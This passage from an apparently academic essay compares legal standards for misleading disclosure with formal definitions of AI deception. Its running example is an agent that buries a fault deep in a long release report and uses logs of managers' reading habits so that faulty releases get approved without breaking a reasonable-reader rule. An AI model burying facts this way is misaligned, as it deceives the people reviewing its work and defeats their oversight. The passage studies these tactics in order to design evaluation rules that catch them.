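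The Third Circuit also held that the company wasn't excused just because some shareholders had discovered the truth before voting. By the same reasoning, the agent wouldn't be excused just because one manager in twenty finds the fault. It might be excused if a bold heading on page 1 directed managers to page 212, but an evaluator would still need to measure how many of them followed the reference.

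In other cases, courts have assumed a more diligent reader. In *Werner*, shareholders were also told that a plan would make the managers' shares worth more, but not by how much. The court held that this omission wasn't material because shareholders could calculate the amount from figures in several annual reports. By contrast, Jin and colleagues' participants often made mistakes with twenty numbers on one screen. A law blog's *No equitable relief for missed notice of meeting* (2006) describes a Delaware case in which investors missed an inconspicuous notice in a press release. The judge disapproved of how the notice was presented but found that diligent readers, especially hedge fund analysts, would have seen it.

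The long report is the kind of voluminous document the doctrine refers to, but it lacks the prominent, contrary message that made *Blanchette* and the advisers' endorsement in *Kohn* easier cases. If page 1 said that the release was ready for approval, the report would resemble those cases much more closely. There is no set page number past which a fact counts as buried. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (2020) explains that a Delaware court held in 1990 that burial isn't suited to a bright-line test, and allowed a company to disclose material litigation in a footnote.

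### The legal rules as formal definitions

Each rule contains most of what a listener-relative definition needs:

| | FTC statement | Article 7(2) | Buried facts doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient model | Reasonable consumer, or reasonable member of a targeted group | Average consumer, or average member of a foreseeably vulnerable group | Reasonable shareholder |
| Baseline | Choice without the deception | Choice after receiving the information clearly and in time | Understanding after a clear, connected disclosure |
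| Intention | Not required | Not required | Not part of the test for burial, but *Kohn* requires fraud for a Rule 10b-5 claim |
| Threshold | Likely to mislead a significant minority and affect choices | Likely to change the average consumer's decision | Conceivable danger of missing the overall importance of a material fact |
| Long report | Probably deceptive if stopping early is reasonable | Probably misleading if an observant manager would miss the fault | Uncertain without a contrary message at the front |

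None of these rules compares the report with silence, so the long report can't pass just by being slightly better than no report, as it does under the regret and belief misalignment definitions.

The thresholds are much less exact than a formal definition would require. Managers miss one fault in twenty even in the one-page note, which is a "conceivable danger" if a court takes those words literally. The *Kas* opinion later uses the phrase "realistic danger", and the note would probably be acceptable under that standard. An evaluator would have to choose a number, such as a 20% chance that the modelled recipient misses the fact.

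### Readers who are less careful than they should be

A rule about reasonable readers can excuse a sender who knows that the actual readers are less careful. How often this happens depends on what "reasonable" means. If a reasonable reader is one who reads when the expected benefit exceeds the effort, a manager can reasonably leave a 300-page report unread, and the rule protects her.

But she should read a 30-page report, which lowers her payoff by only 0.15. Suppose the fault is on page 21, and the agent has logs showing that four in five managers stop at page 10 and the rest read to the end. Managers will then approve 96% of releases. Even if the format still lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, the agent gets 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the note. A reasonable reader would have found the fault, so the agent gains from burying it without breaking the rule. An agent trained under this rule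 could learn to keep its reports just under 120 pages, the length at which reading stops being worthwhile. If "reasonable" means diligent regardless of effort, even burying the fault in the 300-page report may not break the rule.

The usual defence of the reasonable-reader rule is that without it, senders would be responsible for any carelessness by readers. The FTC quotes an earlier decision that an advertiser isn't liable for every misconception, "however outlandish", such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

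The same problem can arise with a clear note. Suppose a manager deletes every message without the word "fault" in its subject line, and nobody else knows this. The agent sends her a one-page note headed "Release report", and she approves a faulty release. If an evaluator applies Sobel's definition using her actual habits, the agent has deceived her, because a different subject line would have alerted her to the fault, even though the agent had no way of knowing that.

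A rule about actual readers also gives managers less reason to read carefully, and adapting a message to the least careful reader can make it worse for others. These are good reasons not to hold the agent responsible for the secret subject-line habit, but much weaker reasons to excuse its use of the logs.

### What the sender could foresee

A rule based on foreseeable readers separates these cases by using the noticing rate the sender could have predicted when writing the message. The table applies only if the agent could easily have sent something clearer.

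| Case | Actual recipient | Foreseeable recipient | Reasonable recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300-page report, and logs show that managers stop early | Deceptive | Deceptive | Depends on the meaning of "reasonable" |
| 30-page report, and logs show that managers stop early | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Clear note, and the agent can't know about the subject-line habit | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
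| Clear note, and the agent knows about the habit | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive |

Only the foreseeable-recipient rule gives different answers for the last two cases, where the message and the manager are the same and only the agent's knowledge differs.

An agent that never looked at the logs and sincerely expected managers to read everything would not count as deceptive under Sobel's definition, even if it could have foreseen that they wouldn't. By contrast, Article 5(3) covers what a trader "could reasonably be expected to foresee". The FTC similarly presumes that omitted information is material if the seller "knew, or should have known" that an ordinary consumer would need it. Neither provision applies generally to careless readers, but a rule that does could use similar wording.

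The FTC also cites the test of materiality in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs. A fact is material if a reasonable person would consider it important, or if the sender knows that this recipient probably will because of her peculiarities. A similar test could work for attention. An evaluator would start with the rate at which a reasonable recipient would notice the fact, then lower that rate if the sender knew, or should have known, that this recipient was less likely to notice.

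This seems the best of the available rules for predictable inattention, although it can require too much of a sender who knows its readers well. If the agent knew that a manager responded only to long daily telephone calls, it would have to make them or count as deceiving her. Halpern's allowance for the burden of the alternative suggests a limit, but the agent would still have to change a subject line, which takes almost no effort.

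The evaluator must also decide what the agent should have known. An agent with access to every past review can predict reading habits better than most advertisers can, but a developer could withhold those records so that the agent seems unable to foresee that readers would miss a buried fact. To prevent this, the evaluator could use the developer and agent's combined information to determine how often they could have expected readers to notice the fact.
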